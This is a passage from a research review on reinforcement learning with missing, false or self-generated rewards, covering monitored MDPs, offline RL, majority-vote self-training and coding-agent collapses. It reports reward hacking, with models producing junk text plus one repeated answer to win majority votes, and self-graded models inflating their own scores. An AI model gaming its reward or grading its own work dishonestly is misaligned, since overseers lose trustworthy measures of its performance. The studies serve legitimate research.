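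*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) gives Millidge's argument some support. The researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of a maze agent's behaviour, and in 80 per cent of queries it pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from the corner. They then had it compare pairs of paths from mazes with the cheese in random places, and trained the agent further on a reward learned from these judgements. Judging was easier than doing for GPT-4 Turbo, which could not solve the mazes itself. Its feedback improved the agent's results in new mazes for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese had appeared during training. But the feedback could affect the agent only through the learned reward, and it did not help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place.

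The coin, key and sphere experiments support Soares insofar as they show skills working in situations where the goal does not. They cannot test the first premise, because none of these agents had general abilities, and the Atari agents' collapses show that narrow skills often fail to generalise at all. They also cannot test Millidge's claim, because the agents had read nothing about what people want and could learn what their designers intended only from the reward. Brown and Young could largely predict an agent's goal from its training, which counts against treating the goal as entirely unconstrained by training. Such predictions are some help to designers, even though the goal is still wrong.

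## Agents that cannot see their reward, or see a false one

The coin and cheese experiments changed an agent's surroundings but not its reward. Researchers have also kept the task the same and either hidden the reward or replaced it with a false one.

### Plants that need water while the owners are away

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes a robot that waters the plants in a home. Its owners reward it for watering a dry plant, but they are often out. The plants still need water while the owners are away, so the robot should keep watering them even when no one is there to reward it.

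The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, a Markov decision process, cannot express this, because it assumes that the agent observes a reward after every action. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a second component called the monitor. The environment produces a reward rᴱ after every action, and the monitor either passes it on or shows the symbol ⊥, which means that the agent observes no reward. The monitor has a state of its own, such as whether a sensor is switched on. The agent may be able to influence that state, for example by asking for feedback, and doing so can bring a separate reward or cost rᴹ. The agent's task is to maximise

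E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ) ]

where the true rᴱ counts at every step, including the steps where the agent sees only ⊥.

The monitor therefore affects what the agent observes but not how well it has done. A household robot that spills water has done badly even if nobody is home to penalise it. Parisi and colleagues say that such a robot should not conclude that all behaviour is equally good when nobody is watching, or that damaging a sensor is a good way to avoid penalties. Their guarantees for learning assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. This assumption did not hold in the boat-racing example.

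### Why an unseen reward is not a zero

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the watering robot in a simulated room of 10 by 10 squares with eight plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first version of the task, it can ask to see its reward at any step, but loses 0.2 each time it asks. The best policy is to water correctly and never ask, but a robot that never asks cannot learn to water.

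The researchers trained three robots with the same kind of network, a DQN, but each robot handled steps without a visible reward differently. One recorded a zero for each of these steps. When this robot waters a dry plant and asks for its reward, it records 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. When it waters the plant without asking, it records 0, although the true total is 1. It therefore learns to keep asking, with a 0.2 penalty each time, even when it no longer needs the feedback. It also records 0 when it waters a wet plant without asking, although the true total is −1, so the mistake appears to have no penalty.

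In the experiment, this robot asked to see its reward all the time, which the arithmetic only partly explains. Asking while walking between plants carries a penalty of 0.2 and gains nothing, even by the robot's own records, so a robot that had learned these values perfectly would have asked only when it watered.

Another robot discarded the steps where it could not see a reward. Discarding unscored runs protects the values in a Q-learning table when a reward stops, but here it left the robot with no data about watering without asking, so it ended up asking whenever it watered.

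The robot that scored highest of the three learned from the predictions of a reward model, a second network trained on the observed rewards to predict the reward for any situation and action. The reward model's inputs don't include whether the monitor is on, so it predicts the same reward for watering a dry plant either way. Asking only takes 0.2 off the total, so the robot soon stopped doing it.

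A reward model is useless until the agent has observed some rewards, and common exploration methods can prevent that. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin next to the agent's starting place and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods optimistically give untried actions a high value, so that the agent tries them and corrects its estimates. In the corridor, the agent takes the small coin but sees no reward, so it can't correct its estimate. The large coin looks equally good but is farther away, and the button has a known penalty, so the agent keeps taking the small coin forever. The paper's own method regularly sends the agent to whatever it has tried least often, even if that looks bad, so the agent eventually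 presses the button.

### Watering cacti

In the next experiment, the robot could not ask for feedback and saw its reward only in the left half of the room. A robot that recorded the unseen rewards as zero would find no benefit in watering anything in the right half. The robot with the reward model watered plants properly in both halves and earned almost as much in the right as in the left.

In the formal theory, this task is unsolvable because the robot's observations fit two possible worlds equally well, and no policy is best in both. In one, the plants on the right need water, and in the other, watering harms them. The robot succeeded because its network treated the plants on the right like the similar-looking plants on the left, which happened to be correct.

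Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1. The robot's input marked cacti differently from other plants, but it had never observed a reward for watering one. It watered the cacti about as often as it watered the ordinary plants, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralisation. Like the coin agent, the robot kept its skill but used it for the wrong goal. More training would not have corrected this, because the robot could not see the penalties.

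To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting weights. The models' ratings tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for unfamiliar ones. At each training step, the method draws N models and improves the policy according to the average rating from the k models that rate it lowest. With k = 5 and N = 10, the policy has to score well on the half of the drawn models that give it the lowest ratings.

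The test took place in a room where the robot could learn about ordinary plants and cacti on the left, while the right half also contained new kinds of plants. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode, about as often as the ordinary plants beside it, although this varied widely between runs. The input described each kind of plant with three digits. An ordinary plant was 110, a cactus 011 and this new kind 100. The new kind differed from a cactus in every digit, which may be why the model rated it so highly. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often and watered the ordinary plants on the right slightly more. The experiment does not settle whether the new plants needed water, and if they did, the cautious robots would have let them dry out.

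Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume the worst about any reward the agent has never observed. In their example, one path leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which, so it takes the gold. Assuming the worst too early would keep an agent from finding out about rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a separate part of the algorithm first makes it look for them. The paper proves an upper limit on how much experience the agent needs before it does nearly as well as is possible under this worst-case assumption.

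The algorithm keeps a separate entry for every situation, so it cannot apply what it learns about one plant to another. In the half-monitored room, it would assume the worst about everything on the right and stay away from that side, and those plants would die. The choice between these methods depends on whether neglecting a plant or drowning a cactus does more harm, and the observed rewards cannot show which.

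### Recordings with the wrong rewards

False rewards sometimes do surprisingly little damage. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings of earlier behaviour, without acting during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

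In one task, a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, must move forward quickly without falling. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, learned to hop well from false rewards on several sets of recordings from random or mediocre policies. The agents often did much better than the recorded policies, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

Both the algorithms and the recordings contribute to this result. An offline agent cannot check what happens outside its data, so these algorithms are pessimistic and assign low values to actions that lead there. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it was given, subject to staying within situations that the recordings cover. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The reward therefore hardly matters if every way of staying within the recordings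 is also a good way to do the task.

Suppose that hopping forward truly earns 0.5 per step, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that γ is 0.99. After negation, hopping forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50. The recordings stop when the hopper falls, so they don't show what happens next, and a pessimistic algorithm may assume −1 per step forever, or −100. Under that assumption, hopping is better than falling even though its rewards are negative. Standing still would be worth 0, but if no recording shows the robot standing still for long without falling, the algorithm may be pessimistic about that too.

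When Li and colleagues used false rewards, they removed the final step of each recording that ended in a fall. This matters because the algorithm could otherwise have learned that a fall ends the run with no further penalty. With negated rewards, falling at once would then have looked better than hopping.

Recordings that cover more kinds of behaviour offer less protection against false rewards. When the hopper's data came from many different policies, it showed several ways to stay upright, not all of them good, and agents with false rewards generally did worse than agents with true ones. In another task, a simulated cheetah runs for exactly 1,000 steps in every recording, so a recording's length does not indicate its quality. In most of these tests, agents with false rewards did at best about as well as the recorded behaviour. The exception was data from near-optimal policies. Every algorithm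 could learn to run at expert level from this data with false rewards, because staying within it means copying an expert.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, such as pushing a block or closing a drawer. ATAC and PSPI trained with false rewards generally matched or beat simple imitation of the recordings. These results are weaker evidence about the role of reward, because offline learning with the true rewards often did worse than imitation.

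The hopper's designers had supplied information about the task without using the reward, by ending the recordings when the robot fell. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training with false rewards as a check on offline benchmarks. If J* is the best achievable score and J_min the lowest true score among agents trained on the three kinds of false reward, their measure of how far the data favour good behaviour is

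J* / (J* − J_min)

With J* = 100, it is 5 if the worst of these agents scores 80, and 1.25 if the worst scores 20. They warn that recordings can also favour bad behaviour, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right policy.

### Language models that read their own scores

A language model with fixed weights can receive its past attempts and their scores as text. If its attempts then improve, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Like the recurrent network that pulled levers, the model receives past rewards as input, so removing or changing the scores tests whether it uses them.

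Song, Moeini and colleagues reported in *Reward Is Enough* (June 2025) that it does. After each attempt at a problem, they added the attempt and its score to the next prompt. They also told the model either to try something completely different or to use its earlier attempts to earn a higher score. GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and wrote short passages in which each paragraph had to end with a given sentence. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini played ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

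In the Game of 24, the scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, which judged after each step whether 24 could still be reached. The model solved 90 per cent of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49 per cent when the attempts were independent. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every score to zero. It was also much worse when they removed the scores and always told the model to try something different.

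In another test from the same paper, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that the attempt recovered. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. This suggests that the scores gave the model information it did not already have. However, a longer abstract can recover more of the wording without being more accurate, and no comparison run kept the old attempts while removing only their scores.

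*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on other tasks and found little effect. The tasks were ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the score is the share of tests a program passes. Each prompt contained past attempts with true scores, random scores, no scores, or flipped scores that labelled the best attempts as the worst. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, did better with past attempts than without them in all four conditions, and its improvement curves were very similar. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones.

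In a stricter version, six models saw the same five attempts at each programming problem, with true, random or flipped scores. Of 360 pairs of a model and a problem, 14 did better with true scores than with random scores, flipped scores or no memory. Another 133 improved regardless of the scores, so about one in ten of the pairs that improved depended on them. The remaining 213 did not improve, so they provide little evidence about which part of the memory is useful.

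The past attempts affected the model mainly by giving it something to copy. Without any memory, 16 per cent of Qwen's programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without scores raised the share to 34 per cent, and the share was still about 27 per cent when every attempt was labelled a failure. True scores had a small effect, making the model repeat the best attempt slightly more often and the worst slightly less often. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising how often the model repeated it from 3 to 13 per cent. Attempts with scrambled lines or deliberate syntax errors were about as useful as intact ones, but attempts at a different problem were not.

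Kwon and colleagues compare this to a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that language models learn almost as well from prompt examples with random labels as from examples with correct ones. If this explanation is right, the attempts mainly show the model what an answer to the problem looks like.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Both studies used ScienceWorld, so a difference in tasks cannot be the whole explanation, but they used different models. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and several of the smaller commercial models, but nothing above 100 billion. Research by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2023 suggests that size matters. Larger models were more likely to follow flipped labels in a prompt, even when these contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 may therefore make more use of a score than Qwen-3.5-9B. But GPT-4.1 mini,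 which is also a smaller commercial model, did worse on ScienceWorld without true scores.

The measures also differ. For their main comparison without scores, Song and colleagues plotted the best result so far on each problem, while Kwon and colleagues plotted the average result at each attempt. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. If it instead repeats its first attempt 50 times, that chance is only 10 per cent, though its average success rate is the same. A change in the scores could therefore alter the best result but not the average, by making the attempts more or less varied.

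Setting scores to zero is also different from removing them. A zero labels a successful attempt as a failure, so a model told to improve on its best attempts may abandon a good one. When Song and colleagues removed the scores, they changed the instructions too, so the constant demand for novelty may have contributed to the drop. False scores alone probably don't explain the disagreement, because flipped scores are also false and did little harm in the later study. Flipped scores did more harm on ScienceWorld when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", so the models seem to find verbal scores easier to use.

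Scores may also be more informative in some tasks than in others. In the Game of 24, a score after each step can show where an attempt went wrong. A single pass rate for a whole program gives less guidance, and a model that can program may be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one without it.

Finally, the later study could have missed a moderate effect. On ScienceWorld, true scores beat missing scores by 2 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7 to 11. That interval includes the 5-point lead that Song and colleagues' method had there over its closest rival, in which the model criticises its own attempts. On HumanEval+, the interval extends to 13 percentage points in favour of true scores. Running GPT-4.1 on the original tasks with true, flipped, random and missing scores, under identical instructions, would help settle the question.

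The evidence suggests that small language models often improve from their past attempts without needing the scores. This result applies to raw attempts. It does not contradict the banking agent's improvement from writing rules after feedback, because Kwon and colleagues did not study that kind of memory in detail. Networks with fixed weights can also learn to use rewards. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on many navigation tasks in which it had to use rewards in its input. In a new grid, it performed nearly optimally after seeing a single reward.

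Qwen retried problems it had just attempted, and the hopper moved in the same simulator that had produced its recordings. Because the tasks stayed the same, these experiments can show whether a skill depends on seeing the reward, but not whether it would survive in a different environment. A robot that waters unmonitored plants correctly might still get stuck if someone rearranged the furniture.

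## Training that continues without a true reward

The flipped scores in Qwen-3.5-9B's prompts could not change its weights, so any harm they did ended with the prompt. But a false reward used in training can do lasting damage. Some developers take this risk by replacing the verifier with the model's own judgement, because RLVR needs a trusted answer to every training problem and these answers are expensive.

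### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training program treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so this proxy reward is informative at first.

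They trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model in all three cases. For two of the collections, this roughly matched the best result of training on true answers. For the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving accuracy slowly.

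As accuracy fell, the model's reward jumped, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer produces answers that always agree with each other. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

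Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times. Five attempts give 12, which is wrong, and three give 15, which is right. The vote picks 12, so GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, reinforces the wrong answer. The next votes are likely to be more lopsided:

| Votes for the wrong answer | Average reward | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of each right answer | True accuracy |
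|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 37.5% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 25% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 12.5% |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none left | 0% |

Once all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the advantages are all zero and the reward no longer changes the weights. Scoring against the true answer again would not help immediately, because all eight attempts would score 0 and the advantages would still be zero. The model could relearn this problem only after a lucky correct attempt, or through training on other problems.

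Taking more votes does not correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, and this error shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. That answer may also be wrong, which cannot be detected from the votes. On a question with two possible answers, more votes help only if the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority answer is wrong 68 per cent of the time with 5 votes and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

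### Why every problem can end up with the same answer

This arithmetic explains how a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it would give that answer to all of them. The number of training problems seems to matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites experiments by Bingxiang He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. The model settled on one answer to each problem, the updates died out, and accuracy stayed high.

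Ding's explanation is that the problems share weights. In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v is a tendency that affects all of them, such as a preference for a particular number, and λ is the strength of its effect. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, so the problems take longer to settle on their own answers as N grows. All the problems push on v together, at a rate that does not depend on N. If half of them lean each way, their pushes nearly cancel at first, but a small random imbalance δ grows for as long as the problems remain undecided. The shared tendency wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

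ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F])

With three votes per problem, the average push towards the favoured answer is F = p(1−p)(2p−1), where p is the model's initial probability of giving that answer. The maximum of F, written F*, is about 0.096 and occurs when p is about 0.79. For illustration, if λ is 0.2, δ is 0.01 and p is 0.625, the threshold is about 230 problems. Raising p to 0.75 increases the threshold to about 4,400. When p is above 0.79, a small imbalance shrinks, however many problems there are.

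Ding also trained a small transformer by majority vote. Removing the shared direction from its output layer prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was worse with larger training sets and less certain starting models. However, forecasts based on the network's initial state underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. The experiment is good evidence about what causes collapse in this network, but the theory does not yet give a reliable estimate of how many problems a large model can safely train on.

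### Wrong votes that still help

Majority-vote training works surprisingly well at first, given how many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the effect that problems in a batch have on one another. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and nearly all of the change came from the other problems. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them.

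This works because the errors largely cancel. If wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, their total effect grows only with the square root of the batch size. The useful part of the update has a common direction, so it grows in proportion to the batch size. A batch a hundred times larger therefore has a hundred times the useful signal but only ten times the error.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. Flipping 20 per cent of the rewards at random left the average direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right reduced the cosine to 0.29, and flipping 31 per cent by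 that rule reduced it to −0.13. On all five models they studied, majority-vote updates pointed in the correct direction on average.

This result agrees with Ding that errors do the most harm when they are shared, and it does not rule out a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues analysed only 20 updates of 256 problems each, about 5,000 problems in total. The DAPO run used 16 problems per update, and its accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, but the shorter run may have ended too early to show a collapse. Errors in that run were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

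Training on true answers also produced a better model within those 20 updates. On 500 test problems, the majority of 64 answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes, and 84.5 per cent after training on true answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give its favoured answer more consistently. But of 66 hard test problems that started with a wrong majority, 13 ended with a right one, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce.

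### Preserving the early gains

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same point in training on different tests, so true answers to 1 per cent of the DAPO problems were enough to choose a good stopping point. Early stopping saves the best version of the model but does not repair one that has already collapsed.

They also took all the votes from the starting model and kept the resulting labels fixed, so the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, however, labels from the starting model produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did. Another option was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed collapse considerably and brought accuracy close to that of training on the full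 set with true answers. The program could choose these problems without true answers, by how strongly the votes agreed.

A few true answers can also steady training if developers choose the right problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong votes were the main cause of collapse in three Qwen3 models, since removing those votes kept performance stable. They then measured the value of correcting a vote by

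‖A − Ã‖

where A is the list of advantages that the true answer would give the attempts, Ã is the list that the vote gives them, and ‖·‖ is the length of the difference between them. In the example with eight attempts, this value is 5.7 when the wrong answer has five votes and zero when it has all eight. A true answer is useful while the model still sometimes gets the problem right.

In a preliminary test, true answers chosen by this measure brought the largest gains, while training with randomly chosen ones still collapsed. But calculating the measure requires knowing the true answers in advance, so the practical version uses two small classifiers. One predicts which votes are reliable, and the other predicts which of the remaining problems are most worth labelling; the method discards the other problems. With true answers for 20 per cent of the problems, this method consistently beat majority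 votes alone and came much closer to the results of training with every true answer.

### Models that award their own grades

A majority vote depends on several attempts agreeing, but a model that grades its own work can earn full reward by giving itself the top grade. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call this kind of control over the measurement of reward "wireheading". If honest work earns r on average and the top grade is 1, always awarding the top grade gains 1 − r per task, so the incentive is strongest on tasks the model does badly.

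One study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward depended on its true score. On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95, while its true score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. The true score reached about 0.20 when it was used as the reward.

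Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Models rewarded by their true scores still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for models that set their own reward. Both conditions used the same grading instructions, so the difference comes from the reward. Inflating grades did not always stop a model from doing the task, since Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right. The study covers two fairly small models and three simple tasks.

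### When almost every attempt fails

Even with an accurate verifier, training can also have little effect if almost no attempt succeeds, because when every attempt in a group fails, none has an advantage to learn from. By itself, this should leave a skill unchanged. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in *LEGO-RL* that supports this. They trained coding agents on four sets of 951 programming tasks, one drawn at random from a larger pool. In a preliminary check, another model had never solved 73 per cent of the tasks in the random set and had always solved 13 per cent, so few were likely to give both successes and failures to compare. The agent trained on that set ended at about its starting level. Agents trained on tasks that the other model had solved one to three times in four attempts generally improved.

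Two other runs ended much worse. In one, Verma trained a model with 14 billion weights to repair about 280 real software bugs, rewarding it only when the tests passed. Within 30 updates, its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens, or pieces of words. Verma interprets this as the model falling back on a short, safe output. But when every attempt in a group fails, short outputs have no advantage over long ones. The run also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no entropy term, so only the few groups with both successes and failures could have changed the weights.

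When only one attempt in a group succeeds, it gets a large advantage, and training reinforces everything the model did in that attempt, including accidents unrelated to fixing the bug. These accidents would tend to average out over many successes on different bugs, but not over a handful. This may explain the collapse better than an attraction to safe outputs, although Verma did not test this explanation. Once the outputs were too short to repair anything, further failures could not restore the longer ones.

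Verma then revised the training five more times, adding the penalty, limits on harmful updates and partial rewards. The last version was stable for 146 updates, but only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test, and the average reward fell from about 0.20 to 0.18. The partial rewards had ended the long runs of zero advantages, but they rewarded activity such as running commands and editing files, which the model could do without fixing a bug.

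Du and colleagues describe the other collapse, in a coding agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over 29 updates, its reward on tasks outside the training set fell from 0.230 to 0.014. The agent initially took about 19 turns per task, using tools to inspect and edit files, but by the end it typically took only one. In a typical late attempt, it wrote its commands as ordinary text in its reply, and the software did not execute them. It may therefore have kept some of its programming skill, which could be tested simply by extracting those commands and running them.

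In this run, scarce reward may have been a result of the collapse. The agent had mostly stopped using tools by the 25th update, but batches in which every group failed appeared only in two of the last three updates. Those batches provided no reward signal, so the dominant influence was the penalty for leaving the starting model, which had grown to 150 times its initial size. In principle, the penalty could have pulled the agent back towards using tools, but the operators stopped the run. Du and colleagues leave the original cause of the collapse open. They also found a growing mismatch between the probabilities recorded when the agent acted and those recalculated during training, which could have been a cause or a result of the collapse.

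### A model that stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a collapse in which they could measure competence directly. The model earned 1 for a right answer, lost λ for a wrong one and received 0 for declining to answer. If q is the probability that its answer is right, the expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q)

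The expected score from answering is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 82 per cent if λ is 4.5. An ideal agent would then answer a question it gets right 90 per cent of the time, for an expected score of 0.45, and decline one it gets right 20 per cent of the time, where answering has an expected score of −3.4.

A neural network may not learn to separate these questions quickly enough. If half the training questions are of each kind, answering all of them loses almost 1.5 points per question on average. Training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, so it also stops answering questions it knows. If the model answers with probability p, the reward and the penalty that should pull the model back both affect this tendency in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so both effects nearly vanish once the model has almost stopped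 answering.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and tested it on 500 others that it usually got right. Within ten updates, its typical probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so its competence remained intact. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model continued to answer. All three repetitions gave this result.

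A developer watching the training reward could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model answers less. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, it took about 6,000 updates before the model began answering most of these questions again. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000.

The usual penalty fails here partly because it is capped. For a model that initially answers 88 per cent of questions, refusing all of them adds a penalty of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a typical weight of 0.01, that is only 0.02 points of reward, much less than the model would lose by answering hard questions. Reversing the comparison between the trained model and the starting model gives a penalty that grows without limit as answers become rarer. Che and colleagues calculate that this version would keep the model's answer rate above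 some minimum.

Che and colleagues instead recommend removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and its reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the reported confidence. Developers apply a confidence threshold only after training, withholding answers that fall below it. With this method, the share of questions that the smaller model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. A separate linear readout estimated the confidence from the model's internal activity. The experiments did not test confidence stated in words or freely phrased refusals.

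## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so how well its skills last depends mainly on how much its new environment differs from the one it trained in. For an agent, the environment includes the text it reads after each action, the commands it can use and the background knowledge it needs. All of these can change at once when an agent moves from a shopping site to a search engine.

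### Training in one environment and testing in five

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one text environment at a time, then tested them in five. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid world with simple errands.

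The table gives the change in score from the untrained model, in points out of 100. Each cell lists the 3-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
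| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

Training in WebShop raised the smaller model's score there by 72.6 points, but its scores elsewhere by only 6.3 on average. Across all five training environments, the two models gained an average of 51 and 41 points where they had trained, and a little over 3 points elsewhere. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 tests in unfamiliar environments and fell in 12. The models therefore mostly kept their original abilities, unlike the many Atari agents that scored almost nothing in altered games. But very little of what the models learned in training was useful in other environments.

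Skills carried over best where two environments shared a step. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into WebShop's search bar. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and the larger model's WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. ALFWorld involves no searching, and in one example a model trained there repeated nearly the same SearchQA query until it failed. ALFWorld is also hard for agents new to it, because it responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives no hint of what a valid command looks like.

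Training on BabyAI did the most harm, lowering the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. If so, adding a similar list to WebShop should restore the score without further training. But this explanation is incomplete, because the smaller model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose by 13 points.

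Skills transferred much better within a single environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1. This is probably because much of what a model learns in WebShop is how to operate the site, which every task there requires. A hard SearchQA question may need a fact that is difficult to find however well the model uses the search engine.

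### Learning several environments in sequence

When developers move a model to a second training environment, it stops earning reward in the first while its weights continue to change. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on each of the 20 ordered pairs of environments and found little forgetting. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the model scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the move. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of a model trained only there. Models that learned all five environments one after another did about as well as a model trained on a mixture, although they forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA.

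Like Brown and Young's retraining of maze agents, this is a milder test than extinction. A model training on TextCraft never encounters WebShop, so any loss of WebShop skill must come from changes to weights that both skills use.

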